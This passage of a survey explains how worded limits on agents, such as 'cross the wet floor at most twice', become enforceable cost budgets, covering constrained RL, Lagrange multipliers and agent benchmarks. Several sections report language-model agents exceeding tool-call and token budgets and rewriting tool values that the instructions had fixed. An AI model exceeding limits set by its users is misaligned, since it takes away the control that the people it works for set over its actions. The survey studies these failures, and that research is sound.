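# Translating quantities in natural-language limits into enforceable cost budgets

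## From a limit in words to a number a machine can enforce

A worded limit is a restriction on a machine's behaviour in everyday language. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot may tell it to "cross the wet floor at most twice" or to "cross it only rarely". "At most twice" is an exact limit because it contains a number. "Only rarely" is a vague limit because people have no agreed number for it. To enforce either order, a program needs a cost, which is the amount to add each time the restricted action happens, and a budget, which is the maximum total cost allowed. The order may leave out one or both. The same problem arises for a shopping agent told to spend "no more than $50 a week".

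Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, made an early attempt to turn limits written in words into a form a machine can enforce. Safety methods at the time required someone to write the limit as a formula, which few owners of a household robot can do. The researchers built a simulated grid in which an agent collects objects among squares of lava, water and grass, and paid crowd workers to put limits into words. Each worker saw the name of a dangerous square and a number of times, from 0 to 5, and wrote an instruction for a friend. One wrote: "Four is the most number of times you can touch water." The agent has to recover the number, among other things, from the instruction.

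### The parts of a worded limit

Someone, or some program, has to settle six things before the robot's first order becomes enforceable.

| Part | What "cross the wet floor at most twice" supplies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Event | a crossing | one passage from edge to edge, a round trip, or every step onto a wet patch |
| Cost of each event | presumably 1 | whether a long crossing costs more than a short one |
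| Number | 2 | nothing |
| Comparison | at most, so a second crossing is allowed and a third is not | nothing |
| Window (the period over which cost adds up) | nothing | a cleaning shift, a day, or until the floor dries |
| What happens when the budget is spent | nothing | stop, go round, ask, or cross and report it |

Only the number and the comparison come straight from the words, and "cross it only rarely" takes those away too.

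Code has to define what counts as one event, even when the wording of a limit seems clear. In the grid of Yang and colleagues, the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever it steps onto a forbidden square. Under that rule, crossing a wet patch three squares wide costs 3, so a robot with a budget of 2 may not cross it even once. The rule suited their task, since the instructions to the workers referred to how often a friend could "stand on" the dangerous blocks, but it does not suit a limit on how often a robot may "cross" a patch. Other researchers count time. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated walking robots that incur a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed threshold, so one long sprint can use up the whole budget.

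The word "action" causes the same difficulty for software agents. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate a mouse and keyboard, clicking a field, typing text and pressing Enter in a single request counts as one batch and three actions. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), a test of language models under shared budgets, counts a command as one action however many computations it contains, and does not count bookkeeping. "At most two actions" would allow very different amounts of work under the two schemes.

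The choice of unit also changes what agents do. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained language-model agents under a budget on turns, where each turn could contain several tool calls (uses of an outside program, such as a search or a payment). The agents made about 1.9 calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns, and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained on task success alone made about one call per turn whatever the budget. If a user cared about calls and wrote the limit in turns, the agent would obey the limit but make many more calls per turn than the user expected.

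Comparison words cause smaller errors. For whole crossings, "fewer than three" and "at most two" are the same limit, while "fewer than two" allows just one. The period a limit covers can matter far more. "At most twice" doesn't specify a period, and research on trained agents usually applies such a limit per episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. If the robot's episode is a single room, the owner has allowed two crossings per room. Even "$50 a week" leaves the period partly undefined. If weeks begin on Monday, an agent can spend $50 on Sunday night and another $50 the next morning.

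An enforceable limit also needs a rule for what happens when the budget runs out. One option is to remove the restricted action from the agent's choices. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), on controllers for mobile-phone networks, does this at run time by keeping a base station inactive when too little of its energy allowance is left. In *$R^3$-Bench*, the program checks the remaining budget before each computing command but leaves available the commands that use no budget, so that an agent with an empty budget can still submit an answer. The robot would also need to plan ahead. If the owner had said "at most three times", the third crossing could leave the robot on the far side of the wet floor from its charger.

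### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical home for such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Tetteh and Fleming take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An agent moves through a series of states. At each step it picks an action according to its policy, which is its rule for choosing, and the next state depends only on the present state and that action. Each step yields a reward and a cost, and the aim is

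$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right]\le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\tau$ is one run, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. The index $t$ numbers the steps, and $T$ is the length of the run. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and the cost, which is never negative, is $c_t$. The expected value $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs, since layouts and choices vary between runs. The budget $d$ limits the average cost over runs, so a single run may exceed it.

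For the robot, $r_t$ could be the area of floor it cleans at step $t$. The cost $c_t$ would be 1 on a step that begins a crossing and 0 otherwise, $T$ would be the length of a shift, and $d$ would be 2. The formula then includes five of the six parts of the worded limit. The event and its cost are in $c_t$, the number and the comparison are in "$\le d$", and the window is in $T$. The formula leaves out the sixth part, which is what the robot does once it has used up the budget.

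Yang and colleagues wrote the cost as $C(s,a,x)$ and the budget as $h_C(x)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $x$ the sentence. Because both depend on $x$, a system that extracts the right number but attaches it to the wrong event has still misread the sentence. In their agent, one part of the network marked the forbidden squares on a map, a separate part predicted the budget, and a running tally recorded how far the agent had exceeded it.

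A tally of some sort is necessary, because a policy that sees only the floor in front of it has no way to know whether this is its second crossing or its third. Lamb and colleagues put the remaining budget $b_t$ into the state itself and update it after every action by

$$b_{t+1}=b_t-\kappa(a_t),$$

where $\kappa(a_t)$ is the cost of the action just taken. Swapping $\kappa$ turns a budget on turns into a budget on tool calls or on tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces.

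Many versions of the formula discount later costs by multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. This can change the limit being enforced even when its wording stays the same. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crossing at step 100 counts as about 0.37. Five crossings from that step on total at most 1.83, so a budget of 2 would allow them. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by setting $\gamma$ to exactly 1 for costs, and Tetteh and Fleming evaluate their policies on undiscounted totals.

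The budget also tends to be fixed at training time, because most training methods produce a policy for one value of $d$, as Yao, Liu and colleagues observed in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). An owner who replaces "at most twice" with "only rarely" presumably wants a different $d$, but the trained robot cannot switch to it unless its policy takes the budget as an input, as the one Yao and colleagues built does. They also note that stricter budgets usually bring lower rewards, so reading "rarely" as strictly as possible would usually reduce the robot's reward.

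### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

Trial-and-error training is good at maximising a single score and awkward with side conditions. The usual remedy folds the budget into the score. Write $J_R$ for the expected total reward and $J_C$ for the expected total cost. Training then works on

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the amount of reward that the policy forfeits for each unit of cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a "learned price of constraint violation". In the simplest scheme, training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price by

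$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\bigr),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. While the average cost is above the budget the price goes up, and when the cost drops below the budget the price can come down.

Suppose the robot could make five useful crossings in a shift, worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points of reward. With no penalty per crossing, it makes all five. This exceeds the budget of two, so the penalty rises, and the robot drops the crossing worth 1 point, then the one worth 2, then the one worth 3. When the penalty is between 3 and 4 points, the robot makes two crossings. The average number of crossings then equals the budget, so the penalty stops changing.

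*CLAUSE* (2025), which trains language-model agents to search a database under several budgets, gives the standard result that, at the optimum, the multiplier equals the reward that one more unit of budget would bring. In the example, a third crossing would add 3 points and losing the second would take away 4, and the multiplier settles between these values. A high multiplier therefore means that the chosen limit gives up a lot of reward, which is useful for the owner to know if the number came from a guess about "rarely".

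In practice, the Lagrange multiplier that penalizes cost can oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the oscillation to the update rule. The multiplier accumulates past excess, so it keeps rising while the cost is over budget and peaks only when the cost has come back down to $d$. By then the multiplier is too high, so the policy becomes needlessly cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cycle repeats. They damped the oscillation by making the multiplier depend on the present excess and its rate of change as well as the accumulated sum.

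None of these mechanisms can detect a wrong $d$. If someone enters 5 where the owner meant 2, the penalty stays at zero, the robot makes all five crossings, and every reading on the training dashboard looks normal.

### Misreading, miscounting and limits that nothing enforces

Suppose the owner comes home and finds that the robot has crossed four times. A program may have taken "twice" to mean two round trips and set the budget at 4. This is misreading, which means deriving from the words a cost, number, comparison or window that the speaker did not intend. Or the budget was 2 but the robot lost track of how much it had used, which is miscounting. Or the budget was 2 and the tally was right, but nothing stopped the robot from crossing again, which is missing enforcement. The wet footprints are the same in all three cases, but a log of the budget and the tally just before the third crossing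 can distinguish them. A budget of 4 points to misreading, a budget of 2 with a tally of 1 to miscounting, and a budget of 2 with a tally of 2 to missing enforcement.

Language-model agents that keep their own tallies often miscount. Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, gave agents long message histories in which several people pay for one another, mixed with irrelevant chat, and asked who owed what at the end. On the longest histories the best model reached an accuracy of 0.16, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded, scored zero. The agents' arithmetic was mostly correct, but they skipped some payments, invented others, and entered some twice. One agent recorded the same 18 euros as "drinks" and again as "beers at the pub". Settling debts among several people is harder than counting crossings, and a single mistake usually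 makes the answer wrong, so the scores exaggerate how badly an agent would keep a simple tally. But an agent keeping a simple tally can make the same mistakes, overspending if it skips an entry and stopping early if it enters one twice. If it records 99 entries in 100 correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 entries without one.

Ordinary software miscounts too. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) catalogued budget overruns in open-source agent software and found a recurring fault in which several agents running in parallel draw on one budget without coordinating. In a reproduction of the fault, the uncoordinated version overspent in all 30 runs, while a version with a counter that admitted one agent at a time never did.

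Experiments by Lamb and colleagues show that stating a budget exactly does not enforce it. Their program wrote the total and remaining budget into the text before every turn, so the model did not have to interpret a vague word or keep a tally. Before special training, the larger of their two models, which was still small at 9 billion parameters, stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of the runs. Training that penalised overspending helped a great deal, though no method brought perfect compliance. Policies trained under a mathematical limit can also exceed it. On one navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from three standard constrained-training methods, all with a budget of 25, and found average costs of 47 to 52.

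Overruns in deployed systems often happen because nothing enforces a cap in dollars. Khan confirmed 63 incidents, including one user's unintended bill of about $2,150. Because Khan searched specifically for failures, the catalogue shows that they recur but gives little indication of how often. Some of the software had no spending cap, and some silently dropped the setting. Other operators capped the number of calls when they wanted to cap dollars. This misreads the limit even if the counter works correctly, because the program adds 1 for each call instead of the call's price. In tests with a cap of about half a cent, such counters let spending reach as much as 1,395 per cent of the cap.

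### Four views on where the number should come from

Better records and stricter enforcement don't help if the limit itself is misread. There are four views on how to handle misreading, which apply, for example, when an owner tells a robot to cross a wet floor "only rarely". One is to train a model on many sentences paired with the budgets their speakers had in mind, so that it learns to infer the number. Another is to leave the limit in words and rely on the robot to judge, before each crossing, whether the owner would accept it. Some engineers would rather translate the sentence, before the robot moves, into software outside its control that counts crossings and blocks any over the limit. The fourth view is that nobody should guess the number and the owner should have to state it.

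## The case for learning the number from examples

People word the same limit in more ways than a programmer could list. When Yang and colleagues gave crowd workers a budget to put into words, one wrote about special shoes for walking on lava, "but only up to 5 times, remember!" Another forbade entering a blue square and added "It is safe to never cross at all", which conveys a budget of zero without a number. A program that looks for a numeral after "at most" would miss both. A model could learn to interpret such sentences from examples paired with the intended budgets.

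Once a model can read limits, it can still use that skill when the task changes. If an owner switches the robot from sweeping to mopping, "at most twice" still means the same thing. If one part of the system reads the limit and another chooses the actions, only the second part has to learn the new task.

Learning the number from examples is most useful for vague limits. No rule can extract a number from "only rarely". If the phrase has a number at all, it comes from how people use the phrase, so researchers would need to ask many people who say "only rarely" how many crossings they have in mind. A model trained on their answers would set the budget before the robot moves. The owner could then see the number and change it, and researchers could score it against what the speakers meant.

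### How the HazardWorld agent learns a budget

Yang and colleagues called their test environment HazardWorld and their agent POLCO, short for Policy Optimization with Language Constraints. Besides the grid of lava, water and grass, HazardWorld includes a version in which a simulated robot steers towards a goal among puddles, vases and moving cubes. The researchers collected 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. Only some of these state a budget, while the others name a distance to keep or a hazard that becomes forbidden after an earlier event. The researchers don't report how many sentences there are of each type. They trained on 80 per cent of the sentences (787 in the grid) and kept the rest for testing.

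Training has two stages. In the first, an agent wanders at random while a program records what it sees, which sentence is in force, and the right answers: the forbidden cells in view and the true budget. Two networks learn from this record. One takes the sentence and the agent's view, a square of 7 by 7 cells, and produces a mask, which is a grid of the same size with 1 on every forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere. The other takes the sentence alone and produces a single number $\hat h(x)$, its estimate of the budget. Training adjusts this second network to minimise the squared error

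$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(h(x)-\hat h(x)\bigr)^2\right],$$

where $x$ is the sentence and $h(x)$ is the budget that the worker had to convey.

In the second stage the policy learns to act on what these networks produce. It receives the view, the mask, the estimated budget rounded down to a whole number, and one more grid. On every forbidden cell, that last grid holds the cost so far minus the estimated budget:

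$$\sum_{t=0}^{t'} \hat c_t-\hat h(x).$$

With an estimate of 2, the value is −1 after one forbidden step, 0 after two and 1 after three, so the policy can use it to track the remaining budget. During testing, the program calculates the cost so far from the mask and the agent's position. An error in the mask, such as one caused by misreading the event, therefore makes the count wrong too. The researchers trained the networks in this order because, when they trained them all at once, the policy adapted to budgets and masks that were still wrong.

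For the main test, Yang and colleagues changed the reward for a key from 3 points to −3, so the agent had to learn to leave it alone. It trained on new maps, with sentences it had never seen, and received no penalties from the true cost function. They compared POLCO with a single network that took in the view and the sentence together, the same network trained for reward alone, and an agent that moved at random.

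In the grid, POLCO overspent less than all three at every budget and collected more reward. Across both versions of HazardWorld, the researchers reported that it earned up to 11 times the reward and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations. The reward figure is high partly because the single network trained under the same limits mostly failed to learn the new task. In the robot version, POLCO did better in most but not all cases, and the researchers considered HazardWorld far from solved.

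### What the HazardWorld results leave untested

The comparison supports separating the reading of a limit from the choice of actions. It gives much less evidence about how well the model reads numbers, because Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy for the predicted budget separately. They measure violations by how far the average cost exceeds the true budget, which can hide reading errors. An agent that misreads a budget of 2 as 4 still scores zero if it finds only one useful forbidden step. An agent with the same budget also scores zero if it takes no forbidden steps in half its runs and four in the other half, because its average is 2.

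In a further experiment, the researchers removed parts of the agent's input to see which mattered. The full agent earned about 5 per cent more reward with about 2 per cent fewer violations. All the agents were given the true masks and budgets instead of predicted ones, to exclude reading errors. The result is evidence that the policy can use a correct budget, but it does not show how much harm a wrong one does.

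The test sentences were new, but their budgets, like those in training, were all whole numbers from 0 to 5. A network could do well by learning to recognise six number words and a few ways of saying "never". Nobody knows how it would interpret "no more than $50 a week".

HazardWorld's larger gap is in vague limits, where the case for learning is strongest. Each worker started from a number and tried to convey it, and none had to write a vague limit. An owner who says "only rarely" may never have had a number in mind, so HazardWorld can't be used to train a model to infer what such an owner wants or to test whether it can.

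### Squared error averages the readings

Suppose that half of the people who say "cross the wet floor twice" mean two one-way crossings, and the other half mean two round trips, which is four crossings. A model that guesses $g$ has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac12(2-g)^2+\tfrac12(4-g)^2 .$$

The expected squared error is smallest at $g=3$. In general, the best guess under squared error is the mean of the budgets that speakers meant by the sentence, which here is a budget that nobody intended. If the two readings were 1 and 5, the best guess would again be 3, with an expected squared error of 4. Guessing either reading would give an expected squared error of 8, so training pushes the model away from both. Nothing in the output distinguishes this 3 from the 3 that the model gives for "at most three times".

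Averaging does less damage when the interpretations are close together. If people who say "a few times" mean 2, 3 or 4 about equally often, then 3 is a sensible budget.

Rounding down adds its own error. An estimate of 2.9 becomes 2, while 3.1 becomes 3, so if the estimates for a true budget of 3 scatter evenly around 3, the agent loses a whole step about half the time. An unrounded estimate of 2.9 in the tally grid has the same effect, because after three steps the tally is 3 − 2.9 = 0.1, already over budget. The policy trains on these inputs, so it may learn to allow for a steady bias. Rounding down errs towards caution, but it doesn't protect against estimates that are too high. If the model estimates 3.1 for a true budget of 2, rounding down still gives 3.

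Both problems come from the design of POLCO, and a different learner could avoid them. Because there are only six possible budgets, the network could output a probability for each. For the ambiguous "twice", it would give 2 and 4 a probability of one half each, and a program using these probabilities could take the lower number or ask the owner.

In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) trained a model along these lines on the board game Risk. Players placed their armies, filled in up to eight constraints from templates such as "I must have troops on at most (number) continents", and then described their strategy in their own words. This produced 1,053 descriptions averaging about 99 words. The model picks each constraint from a list of 190 in which every number is a separate entry, so it can't average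 "at most 2 continents" and "at most 4 continents" to get 3.

The model recovered an average of 5.53 of 8 constraints per description on 30 descriptions it had not seen. Human readers recovered 4.28, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, recovered 3.80. This is the best evidence for the learning view, because a small trained model outperformed human readers. Part of its advantage came from training on about a thousand descriptions, while the human readers had seen one worked example. The writers had also just filled in the form, so their wording may have echoed it. The score mixes numerical limits with constraints such as having no troops on a certain continent, so it doesn't show how well the model interpreted numbers alone. Tambwekar and colleagues did not train an agent to obey the constraints.

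The same players also rated six goals, such as fighting as many battles as possible, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model only had to place each rating in one of five bands, and it got 2.76 of the 6 right. The researchers suspect that each player used the scale differently. If so, more descriptions from other players would help only up to a point, and a model would need examples from the person whose words it is reading. People could also differ in how often they mean by "only rarely".

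### Later systems learn the cost and take the budget as given

POLCO's networks were small and learned English from a few hundred sentences. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, replaced them with language models that had already learned from large amounts of text. GPT-3.5 first condenses the owner's sentence. A program describes what the agent is doing in words, using templates. A second language model then turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cost of a step is

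$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(e_{\text{limit}},e_{\text{scene}})>T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $e_{\text{limit}}$ and $e_{\text{scene}}$ are the two embeddings, $\cos$ measures how similar they are, and $T$ is a threshold that the researchers set.

The method recognises forbidden events well. On one grid layout it caught 98 per cent of violations, and about 90 per cent of its alarms were correct. On a harder layout, agents trained with the condensing step broke the limit 3.2 times per run, compared with 6.8 times for agents trained without it. The method also doesn't need the true cost function, which POLCO used to train its reader.

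But Lou and colleagues set the budget, the allowed total $H$, before training rather than having the system read it from the text. Their 20 sentences per task tell the agent what to avoid, so this omission mattered little. It would matter for limits that include a count, because the training discards the count. The researchers tuned the embedding model on pairs of sentences and labelled a pair as matching when both sentences forbid the same things or behaviour. By that rule, "touch the lava at most once" and "touch the lava at most five times" would match, and the model would learn to treat them alike.

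*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several agents with a system called SMALL. One language model summarises the limit, and another judges whether each agent is violating it. Each violation adds a cost that depends on how closely the agent's situation matches the summary. In one test with two simulated four-legged robots, SMALL cut the average cost from 22.4 to 5.8, while the reward fell only from 12.5 to 11.6. Replacing the embedding of the limit with random numbers raised the cost to 34.5, so the agents were using the meaning of the sentence.

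SMALL takes its budget from the user as a number, which is hard to interpret because the cost of a violation varies with the closeness of the match. A total of 2 might mean two violations or five. The summary might also lose quantity words, because the instructions to the language model include "remove extraneous modifiers". A summariser could easily drop "only rarely" from "cross the wet floor only rarely". Wang and colleagues left limits on shared resources to future work. If two robots are told to cross "at most twice", the system cannot determine whether they get two crossings each or two between them.

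### Judging a whole run against the sentence

A system can also learn a count from examples, without anyone extracting the number from the text. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model called the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT) to predict whether an agent's actions so far have violated a limit stated in a sentence. One network embeds the run so far, another embeds the sentence, and the model predicts a violation when the two embeddings are similar enough. The training data pairs each sentence with runs that end at the moment of violation. For "don't touch lava more than three times", the model should first predict a violation at the fourth touch.

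Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 limits of four kinds. Quantitative limits cap how often the agent may touch something. Sequential limits forbid doing one thing after doing another, such as stepping on lava after water. Relational limits set a distance. "Mathematical" limits give the agent a number of health points and specify how many it loses on each hazard. A mathematical limit is therefore a budget that different events reduce by different amounts, much like a spending limit in dollars.

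In the researchers' test, the model was right 98 per cent of the time and caught 98 per cent of violations, but about 19 per cent of its alarms were false. These figures imply that only about 8 per cent of the test cases were violations, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 92 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues don't break the scores down by kind of limit, so the model's accuracy on counted limits is unknown. They show one run under a limit of eight touches of lava, in which the model assigns the eighth touch a higher cost than anything before it. One more touch would break the limit, which suggests that the model was keeping some sort of count.

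TTCT's sentences are a weaker test of reading than HazardWorld's. A program generated them from templates, so they mostly lack the variety of human wording that was the original reason to learn from examples. The researchers also split pairs of runs and sentences at random between training and testing. Because there were so few sentences, most of those in the test had probably appeared in training too.

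The researchers then trained agents on the model's verdicts and compared them with agents trained on hand-written checks that were always correct. The table shows the share of runs in the grid task that broke the limit. An agent trained with no limit broke it in 88 per cent of runs.

| Training method | Hand-written check | Learned verdict only | Learned verdict plus a cost for each risky step |
|---|---|---|---|
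| Standard Lagrange multiplier | 61% | 56% | 28% |
| Damped (PID) multiplier | 40% | 52% | 28% |
| FOCOPS, another constrained method | 58% | 43% | 48% |

A learned judge can produce safer agents than a perfect hand-written check, partly because it can assign costs before the limit is broken. The check gives a cost only at the step that breaks the limit, so the agent gets little help in learning which earlier steps led there. The full version of TTCT also gives small costs along the way, for example for each touch of lava before the last one allowed. With the two multiplier methods, most of the improvement comes from these extra costs. Without them, the model's verdict alone does better than the hand-written check in two cases and worse in the third, so the two are roughly equally useful for training. Even the best agents broke their limit in more than a quarter of runs.

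This approach changes what the budget means. POLCO charges 1 for every forbidden step and caps the average total at the number in the sentence. TTCT charges 1 when a run breaks the limit in the sentence, so the "three" in "more than three times" becomes part of the definition of a violation and applies to each run separately. That is closer to what the robot's owner means by "at most twice". TTCT still needs a second number, the share of runs that may break the limit. Its formula lets this share depend on the sentence, but the method has no step that predicts it.

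TTCT never outputs the number it has learned, so an owner can't check it. Someone could recover the number by feeding the model made-up runs with one touch of lava, then two, then three, and noting where its prediction changes. Dong and colleagues did not try this. Limits over long periods, such as crossings per month, would also cause trouble because they need very long records, and the model's accuracy dips slightly when runs grow beyond a certain length.

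### Work since 2025 mostly starts from a number

*From Words to Safety* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, reports only a handful of attempts to derive explicit safety constraints from language, and its own method fits sentences to templates. Researchers learn costs from people more often than they learn budgets. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses people's preferences to infer what is unsafe, but the budget is still set by hand for each task, as is standard in the field.

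Research on language models under budgets has concentrated on making them keep to a number that someone else supplies. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, for example, an agent with a token budget was also instructed to announce before each step how many tokens that step would use. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often ignored limits on its reasoning length. The researchers then trained a model on arithmetic puzzles with the limit in the prompt. Stating the limit without rewarding obedience gave inconsistent results, and only one of the rewards they tried gave consistent ones. That reward penalised the model when the length of its output strayed too far from the target, and the permitted gap shrank from 600 tokens to 100 during training.

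These methods could supply the second half of a complete system, in which one model turns the sentence into a budget and another keeps to it. They also suggest an alternative to squared error, which penalizes a budget that is 2 too high the same as one that is 2 too low. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains a model with a much larger penalty for exceeding its budget than for falling short. A similar rule for the model that sets the budget could penalize reading "twice" as four crossings more than reading "four times" as two.

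The learning view still lacks the right examples. The writers in HazardWorld received their numbers from the researchers, and the players of Risk chose theirs from a form before they wrote anything. To learn what "only rarely" means, a model would need limits that people worded freely, each paired with the number of crossings at which the speaker would have objected. It would also need several speakers for each phrase to learn the spread of their answers as well as the average. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since HazardWorld took about $1,500 to build.

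## The case for leaving the limit in words and relying on the agent

An agent that judges each crossing against the owner's sentence doesn't need examples paired with numbers, so it can work even for an owner who never had a number in mind.

The best argument for this approach is that the right number depends on facts that nobody has when the owner gives the order. Suppose a program has turned an order to cross a wet floor "rarely" into a limit of two crossings per shift. If the robot's battery is nearly flat and its charger is on the far side, a third crossing is probably better than letting the robot run out of power in the doorway. If someone has just slipped on the wet patch, even one crossing may be too many. If today's shift covers thirty rooms instead of the usual three, two is far too strict. No single number suits all three cases. A language model can take the battery, the accident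 and the extra rooms into account, along with the usual reasons for keeping off a wet floor.

Exact limits also leave gaps that judgement can fill. A shopping agent told to spend "no more than $50 a week" may have to decide whether a refund frees up money, or which week's limit applies to an order that ships later. A programmer would have to foresee these questions, whereas an agent can settle each one as it arises, or ask. The owner can also change the limit at any point by adding a sentence, such as "not at all while the guests are here".

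The approach also avoids a translation step that loses information, since a budget of 2 omits the reasons and exceptions in the owner's sentence. But the agent still has to interpret that sentence, and it does so at every crossing instead of once, each time deciding whether this crossing is one too many. It has more information each time, but the owner can't look up the threshold it is using, which may change from one crossing to the next and may differ from the owner's.

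AI developers make a similar case about instructions in general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, argues that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the Spec about two opposite errors: following instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in the cases its users didn't foresee, and privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces the person's judgement with the model's own. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, a similar document for its Claude models, puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

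The quoted passage is about intentions in general and gives no rule for numeric limits. OpenAI's argument fits "only rarely" well, because those words leave the number open. It gives an agent much less freedom with "at most twice", where the owner has already chosen the number. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants models to follow a chain of command that includes users' instructions, even when some people might disagree with the result. On that principle, a robot should ask before making a third crossing, even if it predicts no harm. Mowshowitz notes that the new Spec also tells models not to get round a prohibition by delegating. The robot therefore couldn't send a second robot across the floor instead.

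These documents describe how models should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade-press article, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Experiments are needed to determine whether agents keep to limits.

### How an agent keeps a limit on its own

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program sends the model its instructions, the task and a record of every step so far, and the model replies with the next step, such as a tool call. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the record and sends everything again. The limit is a sentence in the instructions, and nothing in the basic loop stores the number of crossings used.

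To obey "at most twice", the model has to find the limit in the text, notice that its next step is a crossing, and count the earlier crossings in the record. If there are already two, it has to choose something else. It must do this before every crossing, and one lapse is enough to break the limit.

The record may also be incomplete, because some systems shorten the long records that long tasks produce. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, built a search agent that sometimes replaces its record with a summary of the main steps and findings. Their program counts tool calls separately, so summarizing can't affect the count. An agent without a separate count would undercount if the summary left out a crossing. Agents can also miscount when the record is complete, as they did in the debt-tracking tests by Shutova and colleagues.

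### Exact limits on tool calls

The clearest evidence on stated limits comes from *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine language models on 200 tasks that require tools. In each task, the agent has about nine tools and must answer one or more questions. The researchers took the tasks from an earlier dataset, had a language model solve each one, and added limits consistent with its solution. Students then checked every task for contradictions.

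Three of the twelve kinds of limit are budgets. They cap the number of exchanges between the model and its environment, the total number of tool calls, and the number of calls to a particular tool. The other nine include limits on the order of calls and the format of the answer. A program checks each step and reports any violations to the model.

Under the strict score, a model had to answer everything correctly without any violations. GPT-5.2 did best, at 18.17 per cent, and most models scored below 15 per cent. A more lenient score also counted runs in which the model corrected its violations after feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 34 per cent on that score but only about 15 per cent on the strict one. The strict score is more relevant to limits on real actions, because the checking program ignores a tool call that exceeds the limit and lets the model try again, whereas a robot given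 the limit only in words will already have moved by the time anyone objects.

The strict scores are low partly because each task combines, on average, seven kinds of limit. An agent that kept each of seven limits 90 per cent of the time, independently, would still break at least one in 52 per cent of tasks. All nine models broke a limit in more than half of their runs, but they could still have kept any one limit fairly reliably. Wrong answers also lower the strict score, so it doesn't measure how often models exceed a count. Ye and colleagues do report, however, that of all the budgets, models broke limits on tool calls most often. They suspect this is because training rewards models for finishing a task by trial and error and doesn't penalise the extra attempts.

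When GPT-5.1 reasoned at length before acting, it broke fewer limits on particular tools but more limits on total calls. Ye and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they did not test. Suppose an agent may call a translation tool three times and make ten calls altogether. Thinking ahead helps it decide which three passages to translate, but may also bring up more things to check with other tools, and each check uses one of the ten calls.

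Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 had slightly lower strict scores when they reasoned at length, partly because they sometimes rewrote values that the instructions had specified for a tool. Keeping the owner's exact words in the instructions therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on them unchanged.

The limits in CCTU are explicit numbers, so misreading them is unlikely to explain most of the excess calls. The scores don't show whether a model miscounted its calls or counted correctly and failed to stop, because they record the calls it made but not its own count of them. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they may do better.

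### Forecasting what a task will need

An agent has to plan if it is to keep a limit without abandoning the job halfway. A robot that may cross twice should predict before the first crossing whether two will be enough. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of forecasting with five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse with budgets for money, time and storage.

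Each agent first worked through its task with no budget. The researchers then replayed the record up to each turn, added the total used so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare that it couldn't finish within the budget. For runs that ended in success, the score was

$$S=\mathbf{1}[l\le R\le h]\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{h-l}{R}\right),$$

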